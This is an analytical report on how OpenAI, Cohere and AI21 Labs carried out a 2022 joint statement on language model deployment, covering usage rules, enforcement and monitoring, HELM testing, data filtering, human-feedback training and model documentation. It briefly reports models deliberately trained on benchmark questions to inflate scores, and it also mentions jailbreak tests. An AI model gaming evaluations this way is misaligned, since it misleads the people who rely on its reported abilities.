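Other additions follow European law closely. The 2025 and 2026 policies ban social scoring, inferring emotions at work or in schools, and predicting from a profile alone whether someone will commit a crime. All three practices appear in OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, which explains what the Act forbids. The bans may date from January 2025, when OpenAI updated its policies to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". OpenAI doesn't limit them to customers in the EU, so the Act seems to have shaped the rules for customers elsewhere too.

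OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents several changes as clarifications, but some of the wording is broader than before. The 2025 policy required human review of high-stakes "decisions". The new one also requires it for actions, transactions and submissions, which matters now that models carry out tasks as well as give advice. OpenAI also expanded its rule against using its models to train substitutes for them. It argues that such training copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, though the rule also protects OpenAI's business.

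OpenAI's reason for the campaigning ban has also changed. After the January 2024 rewrite, OpenAI said it was still studying how well its tools could persuade individuals, in a passage quoted in Mozilla Foundation's *Open Source Research & Investigations*. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI ties the ban to the time that the public, policymakers and campaigns need to develop norms. Under this second reason, the ban has no obvious end point, since no research result would settle the matter.

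### Thirty developers' rules in 2024

Klyman's 2024 study compares the three companies with the rest of the industry at that time. Klyman went through the usage rules of 30 developers line by line and listed every distinct use that any of them prohibited, which produced 127 categories. Klyman then marked which developers explicitly banned each one, counting a match only if the wording was nearly identical.

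Few prohibitions were nearly universal. All 30 developers banned illegal content, and 26 explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, while only 21 explicitly banned material harmful to children. Klyman suggests that some developers may have responded more to political and reputational risk than to the severity of the harm. Only nine developers, including Cohere and OpenAI, banned political content such as campaigning. AI21 and the largest technology companies did not.

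Cohere and OpenAI each prohibited 46 uses. The 18 developers that did not release their model weights prohibited 20 on average, and only one of them, Anthropic, prohibited more than 46, with 69. AI21 stood out for banning all misinformation, while some others banned only deliberate and harmful falsehoods, and for limiting automatic posting. Four other developers, including Cohere, also restricted automatic posting, but Cohere's November 2024 policy no longer mentions it.

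The totals are a poor measure of strictness, as Klyman acknowledges. A developer that bans "all harmful content" in one line scores lower than one that lists 20 examples, even if the short rule covers more. The results are also out of date for these companies. In April 2024, Cohere explicitly banned content promoting eating disorders but not weapons-related content, and OpenAI did the reverse. Since then, OpenAI has added a ban on content promoting eating disorders, while Cohere has added one on weapons-related content and dropped its explicit mention of eating disorders.

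The study is still useful evidence that the industry had mostly not converged two years after the joint statement. Klyman argues that the differences between developers' rules make misuse easier, partly because people who use several models can't keep track of what each one allows. Cloud companies have a related problem. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including AI21 and Cohere, and would have had to apply several substantially different sets of rules to enforce them all.

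### Who decides what counts as spam

Soon after the statement came out, Chris Potts objected to its heading "Prohibit misuse" on the CS224U Podcast, saying it was unclear who would do the prohibiting and what would count as misuse. Even spam and astroturfing could be hard to judge. Potts imagined using a model to spread information about world events that Potts considered vital, only for somebody to call it spam and demand that the provider shut it down.

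Percy Liang replied that this was the problem of content moderation, which social media companies had faced for years. Liang thought any answer would be imperfect, but that providers of language models could learn from what had worked for those companies and perhaps do better.

The comparison with social media is fair but not very reassuring. Klyman notes that social media companies regularly face accusations of enforcing their rules unequally, and that marginalized groups have fewer resources to persuade a company that their content is acceptable. A language model provider also has less information than a social network, because it can see the text a customer generates but often not where that text ends up. The same paragraph can be a newsletter or spam, depending on whether the recipients signed up for it.

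More precise definitions help with part of this. Cohere's older test, whether a message was unsolicited, is easy to understand, but it would rule out Potts's message about world events along with advertisements for fake pills. AI21's limit on automatic posting applies regardless of content. OpenAI's long list of campaign examples settles many cases but leaves "scaled" undefined. Niko Felix's defence of broad principles has some merit, because a short rule against harming others can cover a misuse that nobody thought to list. But the January 2024 rewrite showed that broad wording also lets a provider permit something it used to forbid.

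In practice the provider decides what counts as misuse. Cohere's older guidelines reserved the right to cut off customers for unlisted harms at its "sole discretion", and AI21 may suspend access if it believes a customer has broken the rules. OpenAI lets customers appeal, but it handles the appeals itself. Klyman argues that companies lack the legitimacy to make these choices alone for a technology with so many uses, and that they write the rules largely to reduce their own legal and reputational risks. In Potts's example, the person spreading the message and the person complaining about it would both depend on the provider's judgment, though only one of them is its customer.

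## How the companies enforce their usage rules

Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs recommended that providers enforce their usage rules, because published rules do little unless the provider can find out who is breaking them. They suggested rate limits, content filters, application review and monitoring as optional tools. OpenAI dropped application review within six months of signing the statement.

### Rate limits and content filters

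A rate limit depends only on quantity. The provider refuses further requests once an account reaches its cap on requests or text. This slows down spammers, who need large volumes, and limits the damage if someone steals a customer's access key. But small-scale misuse stays under the cap. The GPT-3 bot on Reddit made roughly 1,400 posts a day, which is far too many for an ordinary forum member, but a busy customer service bot could easily write as much. People can also get around the cap by opening several accounts. Cohere bans automated ways around its usage limits, but it needs another kind of check to detect them.

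A content filter, usually another trained model, scores how likely a prompt or an answer is to contain, say, hate or encouragement of self-harm. If the score passes a threshold, the provider or the developer can block the text or send it to a person for review. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

In November 2021 OpenAI offered its customers a free content filter and was testing narrower ones for particular kinds of content. It also banned adult content because its filtering could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. The company said it intended to allow more as the filtering improved.

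The filters have since improved. In its 2024 transparency report under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, OpenAI said a new version of its moderation model did 42% better on an internal test. The test measured precision (the share of flagged items that deserved a flag) and recall (the share of harmful items that the filter flagged) across all possible thresholds. The report gives the improvement but not the scores, so readers can't tell from it how much harmful text the filter still missed.

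Even a very good filter has trouble detecting text that is harmful only because of how someone uses it. A phishing email that pretends to come from a human resources department looks much like a genuine HR email, and a fake product review looks like an honest one. To catch these, a provider has to know something about the customer as well as the text.

### Application review at the three companies

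In an application review, a developer describes a planned product and the provider's staff decide whether it may serve live users. Of the four tools, only review can stop a whole product before the public uses it. It works best against honest mistakes. For example, the developer of a political message generator would learn from OpenAI's reviewers that the company bans such products. Review is weaker against people who lie on the form or change the product after approval.

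The three signatories differed on whether developers needed company approval. Cohere's older guidelines required every developer to outline a use case and have Cohere approve it. AI21 lets customers who follow its rules serve live users "without any additional approval".

AI21 was stricter in 2021, when it still reviewed large-scale applications. The newer wording appears in a printed copy of AI21 Labs' *Responsible use* dated 8 August 2024. It was probably in place by that April, since the page had last changed four months earlier. It may be much older, because the page refers readers to the technical paper on AI21's 2021 Jurassic models for an evaluation of bias. It is therefore unclear whether AI21 had stopped its reviews by the time it signed the statement.

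Cohere seems to have dropped its requirement that every application be approved, too. Its current usage policy does not mention approval. Cohere reserves the right to restrict, suspend or terminate a customer's access after a violation. It may still question business customers before signing contracts with them.

### Why OpenAI stopped reviewing applications

The end of review at OpenAI is easier to date because the company keeps a changelog of its usage policies. In March 2022 it restructured its rules under the name "App Review", and on 7 June it sorted them by category of application. On 25 October it told developers that they no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application, as long as they complied with its policies. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it stopped requiring developers to register applications and said it would look for violations with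 automated and manual methods.

OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications, a change it expected to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". A user of its developer forum copied the company's explanation into a thread titled *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

The first half of that claim is plausible, though OpenAI published no figures to support it, and the second half is obviously true. A reviewer sees a description of a product, whereas monitoring shows what people do with it. OpenAI had also written in March 2022 that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and reviewers will struggle to screen for misuse that nobody has thought of. In November 2021, OpenAI already had tens of thousands of developers on its platform and only a few hundred staff, so it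 would have had trouble reviewing every product even if reviews had worked perfectly.

The main objection is that OpenAI now checks products after release, when a harmful one may already have hurt someone. Review and monitoring also catch different people, so OpenAI could have kept a quick review for the riskiest products and monitored the rest. It had used application categories since June, so it had some basis for deciding which products to review.

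In another forum thread, *New Open AI App Review Process*, developers raised more practical concerns. One recalled long delays under the old system and welcomed the speed of the new one. Another worried about spending months on a product and learning only after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. Some wanted approval in principle before building anything. There are only a handful of these comments, but they show that review had helped honest customers as well as inconvenienced them.

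### How monitoring works

Monitoring covers what customers send and receive, and how they use their accounts over time. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, the company detects violations with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. It also takes reports from users and outsiders.

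OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mostly about violence and ChatGPT, describes what happens after material is flagged. A trained reviewer reads it and the surrounding conversation, looking for patterns in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer study, or find a violation. If a violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to block new ones. If it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police. OpenAI uses human reviewers because its automated systems can detect a warning sign but may not fully capture intent or nuance.

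Less serious cases start with a warning. By 2024 OpenAI had a system that tracked each account's violations, sent warnings automatically, and could close the account after repeated misuse. Staff usually made the individual findings of misuse that led to a closure.

This can catch things that no application form would reveal, such as a long series of messages that look harmless individually. But OpenAI sees only the part of an operation that runs through its own models. For example, some apps ask each user to supply their own OpenAI access key, and the forum users discussing the end of registration wondered whether OpenAI let such apps store the keys. They reasoned that OpenAI could notice one server using many different keys but could not see whether the server was storing them.

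The same limit matters more with organized abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after earlier enforcement and had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI could read the prompts but had no access to the videos. In a February 2026 report in the same series, OpenAI wrote that such activity was seldom limited to one platform. Location checks don't help much either. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

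Model providers sometimes first learn of misuse from another company. In *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI says it began investigating a scam network based in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp. The network had used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams and to impersonate police. WhatsApp was in a better position to notice the network because a messaging service can see suspicious contact patterns that a model provider can't.

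A company can also find a violation and ban the account but misjudge what else it should do. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the Canadian community of Tumbler Ridge, the site of a mass shooting, because the company had not alerted the police to an account it had banned the previous June.

In another case, a woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, saying that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. The two sides disagree about when OpenAI learned of the situation. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI said it suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it first learned of it. The woman's lawyer said OpenAI had refused to act for months. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over the chat logs.

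### Where OpenAI brought approval back

OpenAI has since returned to approving some uses in advance, and now requires approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work. It considers who the customer is, what they want to do, and what safeguards they have. Each approval covers only that customer and that use, under the conditions attached to it.

In its principles for these partnerships, OpenAI acknowledges that giving any government powerful AI risks concentrating power, and that OpenAI itself is neither elected nor an oversight body. This is awkward because the company decides which government uses to allow and presumably earns money from the ones it approves.

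In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, about its contract with the US military, OpenAI criticized other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. OpenAI said that it, by contrast, kept control of its own safety systems, provided the models through the cloud, and had security-cleared staff involved. The comparison flatters OpenAI, but it rests on the same argument as the joint recommendation, that a provider without technical controls has to trust its customers to follow the rules.

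The November 2026 policy also requires approval for "model-access intermediaries", meaning services that let other people use OpenAI's models directly, such as a website that sells access to many companies' models through one account. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains that building a model into an app's own features does not by itself require approval. OpenAI's business terms already barred customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts, so the new requirement may partly be a way to allow some of this trade under supervision.

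OpenAI gave no reason for the requirement in its summary of the changes, but monitoring is a likely one. An intermediary serving thousands of people can look like a single large customer, and OpenAI can't ban one of those people without the intermediary's help. An intermediary could also hide who is breaking the rules by collecting OpenAI's output to train a competing model.

In June 2026, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*.

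All this is much narrower than the review that OpenAI abandoned in 2022, which applied to ordinary commercial products. A company can still launch a companion chatbot for lonely people without asking OpenAI, although it has to follow the usage rules.

### OpenAI's enforcement figures

OpenAI has published a fair amount about its enforcement since 2024, but the numbers are hard to interpret. The largest is the 126,597 reports it made to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child safety cases, in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. This figure is not a count of offenders, because OpenAI explained in an earlier report that it may file several reports about the same user or piece of content.

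The figure shows that OpenAI can detect at least one kind of violation on a large scale. But images of child abuse are unusually easy to detect automatically, because software can compare uploads with databases of known images. No such database exists for newly written spam or propaganda, so the figure is weak evidence of how well OpenAI finds those.

OpenAI publishes case studies of scams, hacking and covert influence. By its own count, it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. Some were not very effective. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation around a supposed think tank in Israel that seems to have reached few people. The case studies are good evidence that OpenAI investigates misuse and bans people for it, but they can't show what share of the misuse it finds,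 since nobody knows how many networks it missed.

OpenAI also said that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not give figures for earlier quarters, a breakdown by country, or the number of arrests or charges.

OpenAI linked to a news report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, to show that the referrals help. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. The police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet, so the arrest must have been around 20 June, before the quarter in question began. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were left out,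 investigators lacked some of the context that OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to consider.

OpenAI's transparency page does not give the total number of accounts the company bans. It does count government requests for user data. Requests for information other than the content of conversations rose from 224 in the second half of 2025 to 620 in the first half of 2026, but many of these may have had nothing to do with a broken usage rule.

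EU law requires OpenAI to publish data on content moderation, which it does in separate tables. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read them. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, and counts both actions when it takes two over one piece of content, so a careless reader could easily overestimate the number of people cut off. The services covered are ChatGPT and its search function, customized versions of ChatGPT, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. The API is not listed, even though the joint statement drew on experience selling API access.

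### Appeals and complaints

Users can generally appeal when OpenAI closes their accounts, and a person reviews the appeal. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page sets a target of 10 business days for reviewing reports, appeals and complaints, with more time for complex reports.

Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting system by submitting 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT answers from the account of a fictional 13-year-old in Ireland. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content* describes the result. The researchers received one reply in two weeks, and it did not indicate which report it was about. This is limited evidence of poor enforcement, because the test measured only replies, and OpenAI may have read reports without answering them. OpenAI says on its UK page that it follows up only if it needs or has more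 information. The reports were also about the model's own output rather than a customer's misuse. Still, someone who reports a problem and gets no reply can't tell whether anyone looked at it.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report on violence and other safety issues every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to including account bans or any other particular metric.

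### What Cohere and AI21 tell their customers

Cohere and AI21 tell their customers much less about enforcement. Neither company's usage rules include figures on violations or suspended accounts, and neither describes a way to appeal.

Cohere relies partly on people to report problems. In its older guidelines, it asked for reports of apparent violations within 24 hours. It also allowed anyone to attack its models to find weaknesses, as long as they reported the harmful results immediately. Under the current policy, Cohere asks for immediate notice of violations and offers an email address and a thumbs-down button for bad output. Security and safety researchers whose tests would otherwise break the rules now need Cohere's authorization or have to follow its disclosure policy. Cohere also sells private deployments that run on a customer's own premises, where it can probably see much less of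 what the customer does.

AI21 leaves much of the day-to-day checking to its customers. Developers of larger applications handle their users' reports of harmful text themselves, and AI21 does not ask them to forward those reports.

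## Testing models, reducing harm and documenting weaknesses

A customer who follows every usage rule can still get a false or insulting answer, because the model has faults. The two recommendations on unintentional harm deal with those faults. They make most sense as a sequence in which the provider tests the model to find its faults, changes the training text or the model to reduce them, and then tells customers which ones remain. The later steps depend on the testing, because a company can't reduce a weakness or warn customers about it if it hasn't found it.

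### Stanford's tests of 2022

In November 2022, five months after the statement, Stanford's CRFM published HELM, a set of tests covering models from all three signatories. Percy Liang was already leading the project when the statement came out. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of 30 models from 12 organizations on 42 "scenarios", each a task in a particular kind of text, such as summarizing news articles. Typically, the prompt contained five solved examples followed by a new question, and software scored the model's answer.

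For the 16 main scenarios, the researchers tried to measure seven things: accuracy, calibration (whether a model is right about as often as its probabilities imply), robustness (whether it performs well despite errors such as typos), fairness (whether, for example, it performs equally well on text in another dialect), bias, toxicity and efficiency. Accuracy alone can be very misleading. A model from Microsoft and Nvidia scored 72.6% on questions about stories, but only 38.9% after the researchers made small changes to the text, such as adding typos.

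Before HELM, a model had results for only 17.9% of the main scenarios on average, which HELM raised to 96%. Liang and colleagues knew of no earlier public results for Cohere's largest model or AI21's mid-sized one. The Cohere version is dated 9 June 2022, a week after Cohere had recommended "comprehensive" evaluation to other developers. Cohere may have tested the model privately, and it had published toxicity figures for its 2021 models, but customers had little public information for comparing suppliers.

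OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions, came first for accuracy, robustness and fairness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, it scored 62.0%, while the runner-up, from Anthropic, scored 36.2%. On school mathematics problems, two OpenAI models scored 52.1% and 35.0%, and no other model, including AI21's and Cohere's, got above 16%. Cohere's model was still among the five most accurate overall, despite having less than a third as many parameters as GPT-3.

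The same tests found serious faults in the most accurate models, which a provider testing only for accuracy would have missed. One set of questions, BBQ, checks for social bias, partly by asking about people when the text doesn't contain enough information to answer. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had by far the best score on BBQ, 89.5%, but it was one of only three models whose answers to the ambiguous questions leaned towards common prejudices. The other models leaned the opposite way. Text-davinci-002 was also good at writing realistic headlines for a disinformation campaign, and it was among the models most likely to reproduce long passages from popular books word for word.

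All the models produced little toxic text in ordinary tasks and much more when the prompt was toxic. A single average rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much toxic text a model will produce in, for example, a chat product with angry users.

Liang and colleagues acknowledged that HELM had limits. It covered only English. Scores also depended on the format of the test. Meta's OPT-175B got 79.1% on one set of multiple-choice questions when it scored each answer separately, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when all the answers appeared together. Nobody outside the companies knew whether the models' training data included the test questions.

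That last problem has become more important as public tests have become a way to advertise models. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models that were deliberately trained on the test questions from HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM with ten scenarios. A company could do the same by accident, because the questions are on the web, where most of its training text comes from.

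Any of the three signatories could have afforded testing on this scale in 2022, although each would also have needed staff to do the work. Liang and colleagues spent $38,001 on the commercial APIs and used about 19,500 GPU hours to run the open models.

### Testing in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, AI21 and OpenAI were both publishing more about risks than most of their competitors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 companies disclosed about their main models. Twelve published tests of what their models could do, but only four, including AI21 and OpenAI, tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. AI21 and OpenAI were also among the five that named the outside parties they paid to look for risks.

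Only AI21 and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests. OpenAI, but not AI21, was one of three companies that published evidence on how well their safety measures worked. None of the 13 companies disclosed how far their training text overlapped with the test questions, so the problem from 2022 remained. Cohere declined to take part, and the researchers did not score it.

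OpenAI has changed what it tests for. In March 2022, it said that existing academic tests were a poor match for the problems it saw in practice. Some were too narrow, measuring only gender bias about occupations, for example, while others labeled every kind of harm "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions, though customers mostly ask models to write.

The newer tests are closer to actual use. In the 2025 system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI checks whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones, such as a request to translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. OpenAI also tests the model with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals, and measures how often it invents facts when asked about real people.

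In 2025 OpenAI also opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a website for results of this kind. According to eWeek, another automated system grades the answers. OpenAI said it would keep changing the tests, because older ones stop showing meaningful differences once most models do well. Changing them is sensible, but it makes progress hard to follow over several years, since a rising score may come from an easier test.

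AI21's public account of its risk work is much more general. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where companies describe how they manage risk, AI21 wrote that it classifies risks by the OECD's AI principles, such as fairness, transparency and robustness. A developer would still need to know how often a given model violates these principles.

Outside testers have also evaluated AI21's models, mostly for capability. Vals AI's *Jamba 1.6 Mini* ranks a small, cheap AI21 model from March 2025 last of 98 on a programming test, last of 89 on a broad test of knowledge and 82nd of 110 on legal questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the other models include much larger ones. But low accuracy can cause unintentional harm if a customer relies on the model's answer to a legal question.

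### Filtering the training text

A developer that finds a fault in a model can try to remove the source. Language models pick up insults and prejudices from their training text, so developers use software to filter out some documents before training.

OpenAI admitted in its March 2022 post that it had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and was "not as aggressive" in filtering toxic text from the training data as it might have been. It then sold the model to the public. A developer can't remove a document from a finished model, so correcting the mistake properly meant filtering the text for the next one. OpenAI said it had since put more work into filtering. It had built classifiers to find erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm in the training text, and it used its toxicity tests to check the effect of removing them.

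More unusually, Cohere kept two versions of its training text. Cohere's *Data Statement*, which is undated, says the unfiltered version was about 3 terabytes and the filtered one about 200 gigabytes, or roughly 7% as much. Cohere trained its text-writing models on the filtered version. It used the unfiltered one for its models that analyse text, because a model must be trained on examples of hate speech to recognise it for a moderation team. The roughly 93% that Cohere filtered out included hateful text and text that was "otherwise undesirable", but Cohere did not say how much of each it removed.

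Filters can introduce new biases. The crudest kind drops every document that contains a word from a list, which removes racist posts but also articles about racism and posts by people objecting to it. Cohere said it avoided such lists for this reason and tried to judge words in context so that it would not "silence marginalized voices". OpenAI also warned that filtering could create harmful biases and that it was hard to define what to filter. If a filter removes too much writing by or about a group, the model learns less about that group and will probably serve it worse.

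HELM's results suggest how easily this could happen. When Liang and colleagues asked language models to spot toxic comments, most did badly, and OPT-175B was right only 50.1% of the time, about the same as chance. When the researchers altered the wording slightly, its accuracy fell from 51.3% to 8.8% on comments mentioning Black people and from 50.8% to 24.3% on comments mentioning white people. These were general-purpose models answering a prompt, and a classifier built for the job should do much better. But a developer would still need to check its filter for such differences between groups before using it on billions of documents.

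Filtering also can't add what is missing from web text. Cohere acknowledged that the views in its training text, like those in similar collections, skewed "young, white, and male", and said it wanted more varied data. At the time, it trained its models only on English documents, though its software for detecting other languages was imperfect.

It is difficult to tell whether OpenAI's filtering has improved since GPT-3. In the system card for o3, a model released in 2025, OpenAI mentions "rigorous filtering" and says that it removes personal information and uses classifiers against explicit material. It doesn't say exactly what it removes or how often the filters are wrong. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the same index of disclosure, gives this account no points on any of three questions about how OpenAI processes its data. To earn them, OpenAI would have had to list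 all its methods and explain what each was for and how it worked.

### Training on people's judgments

Developers can also change how a model behaves after its main training. The statement recommends learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the best-known early experiment, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which aimed to make GPT-3 do what a user asked. Without further training, GPT-3 might answer a question with more questions if similar text usually continued that way.

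The experiment had three steps. Hired labellers first wrote good answers to around 13,000 prompts, many of which customers had typed into OpenAI's website, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the labellers ranked several machine-written answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, OpenAI had GPT-3 generate new answers, scored them with the reward model, and adjusted GPT-3's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The resulting model differed from GPT-3 only in this extra training.

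Labellers preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, although GPT-3 is more than 100 times as large. On tasks such as summarizing a given text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It also produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but it was not significantly better on two standard tests of social bias.

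The 85% figure measures which answers the labellers liked on the kind of prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, and people can like a wrong answer. The figures on invented facts and toxic text are more relevant to harm. They improved, but the models still produced plenty of both. The weak result on bias agrees with HELM's finding of prejudiced guesses in text-davinci-002 and with the hidden anti-Muslim bias that Hemmatian and colleagues found in InstructGPT.

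HELM gave some outside support for the method. The only two large models it tested that had been given this sort of extra training, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and a model from Anthropic, both ranked in the top three for accuracy, robustness and fairness. Anthropic's model had less than a tenth as many parameters as the Microsoft and Nvidia model. Liang and colleagues took these results as a sign that the training had broad advantages. They noted that the public knew very little about how OpenAI had built text-davinci-002, so other differences might explain part of its lead.

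OpenAI had not begun this work for commercial reasons, but it had a business reason to continue. It reported in March 2022 that developers overwhelmingly preferred the InstructGPT models. Customers who need a model that stays on topic and doesn't insult people want much the same thing as safety researchers. OpenAI accepted that these interests would not always match. For example, fully automated copywriting can help a seller while filling the web with poor text. In such cases human feedback will make the model better at the task without reducing the harm, because the people harmed are neither the customers nor the labellers.

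### What a useful record of weaknesses contains

Some faults will remain after testing and harm reduction, and the statement recommends that providers document them, giving insecure code as an example. OpenAI wrote in the overview of its GPT-4 system card that the model could produce code that is "compromised or vulnerable". That warning is honest, but it doesn't give a developer enough information to decide whether to use the model for a payment page.

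To make that decision, the developer needs to know how often the problem occurs, in which version of the model and in what kind of program. The two measurements of GitHub Copilot described earlier show why the kind of program matters. The rate of insecure code was about 40% in the deliberately risky tasks of 2021 and 24.5% in later JavaScript snippets from real projects. Because the tasks were different, the lower figure doesn't show that Copilot improved by that much. A developer building a login page should probably pay more attention to the 40% figure, while one writing a script to rename files can mostly ignore both figures.

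A good record would therefore include the rate, the test that produced it, and what makes the problem worse. It would also include advice for the developer, such as having a security specialist check any code that handles passwords. The statement recommends this kind of safety advice for particular models and uses.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers, does some of this. It suggests that a customer service tool should, where possible, show the user an existing help article instead of writing a new answer that might be invented. It also tells developers to give users a way to report problems and to have a person read the reports. But its one-sentence warning about limitations covers false answers, offensive text and bias together, and leaves developers to test the model for their intended use.

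### The three companies' cards

OpenAI, AI21 and Cohere document different things. OpenAI's system cards for its main models are mostly test reports. For GPT-4, the company brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers, and the GPT-4.5 card covers refusals, jailbreaks and invented facts. The cards describe the models' behavior in detail but include very little about how OpenAI built them.

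Cohere's earlier usage guidelines referred developers to separate model cards for its writing and analysis models, and asked them to give their own users a link to the card and an explanation of how the product used the model's output. The joint statement doesn't go that far. Without such a link, a job applicant whose letter goes through a Cohere model would have no way of knowing about the model's biases, even if the employer had read all the documentation. Cohere's documentation also included the toxicity rate of its 2021 models.

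AI21's documentation for its Jamba models contains less information about how they behave. AI21 lists certificates for security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover how a company protects information, not what its models write. The section on ethics opens with the company's mission. The European Open Source AI Index, in its *Jamba* entry, found the weights for Jamba2 Mini, which AI21 released with open weights in January 2026, but no sources for the training data.

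Cards are hard to compare, even for specialists, because each company chooses its own tests and layout. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns them into a set of trading cards so people can compare the safety evidence for different models and see what is missing. The set includes OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model did not need a separate one because it was not a "frontier" model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*. This reasoning makes some sense for extreme dangers, which a less capable model is less likely to pose, but little for the ordinary weaknesses covered by the joint statement. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 to developers for programming, so customers had good reason to ask about insecure code, and the statement has no exception for models that aren't the company's most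 powerful.

Larger companies have had similar lapses. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google was significantly late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and that British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Google had also supported the joint statement, with a quotation praising the promotion of "documentation towards AI safety". Meta, which had no part in the statement, published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report.

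A late model card is a problem because developers choose a model and build it into their products in the first weeks after its release. By the time the card arrives, they may be reluctant to start again.

Most chatbot users never read a system card and rely on what the company tells the public. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies.

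### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's CRFM and researchers at several other universities have made the most systematic comparison of what the companies disclose. Since 2023 they have scored AI developers on 100 questions, called indicators, about how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company gets one point for each question it answers in enough detail.

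| Edition | AI21 | Cohere | OpenAI | Average of all companies | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 37 | Researchers' search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 75 | Declined | 49 | 58 | Reports submitted by the companies |
| December 2025 | 66 | Declined | 35 | 41 | Company reports, or the researchers' own search where a company sent none |

AI21's score rose by 50 points in seven months as the company became much more open, largely in response to the index's questions. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to fill in a report, which could include facts they had never published. Roughly half of AI21's points in that edition came from such new information. For example, Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) records that the company trained its Jurassic-2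 model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a figure it disclosed through the index.

The change didn't entirely last. In 2024 AI21 also disclosed the computing power and energy used to train Jurassic-2. It disclosed neither figure for Jamba 1.6, the model in the 2025 edition, nor did it disclose the amount of training text.

The 2025 scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged, replaced 55 with new ones and altered the rest, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for vaguely describing what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. OpenAI's fall from 49 to 35 therefore partly reflects a harder test. The scored model also changed, from GPT-4 to o3.

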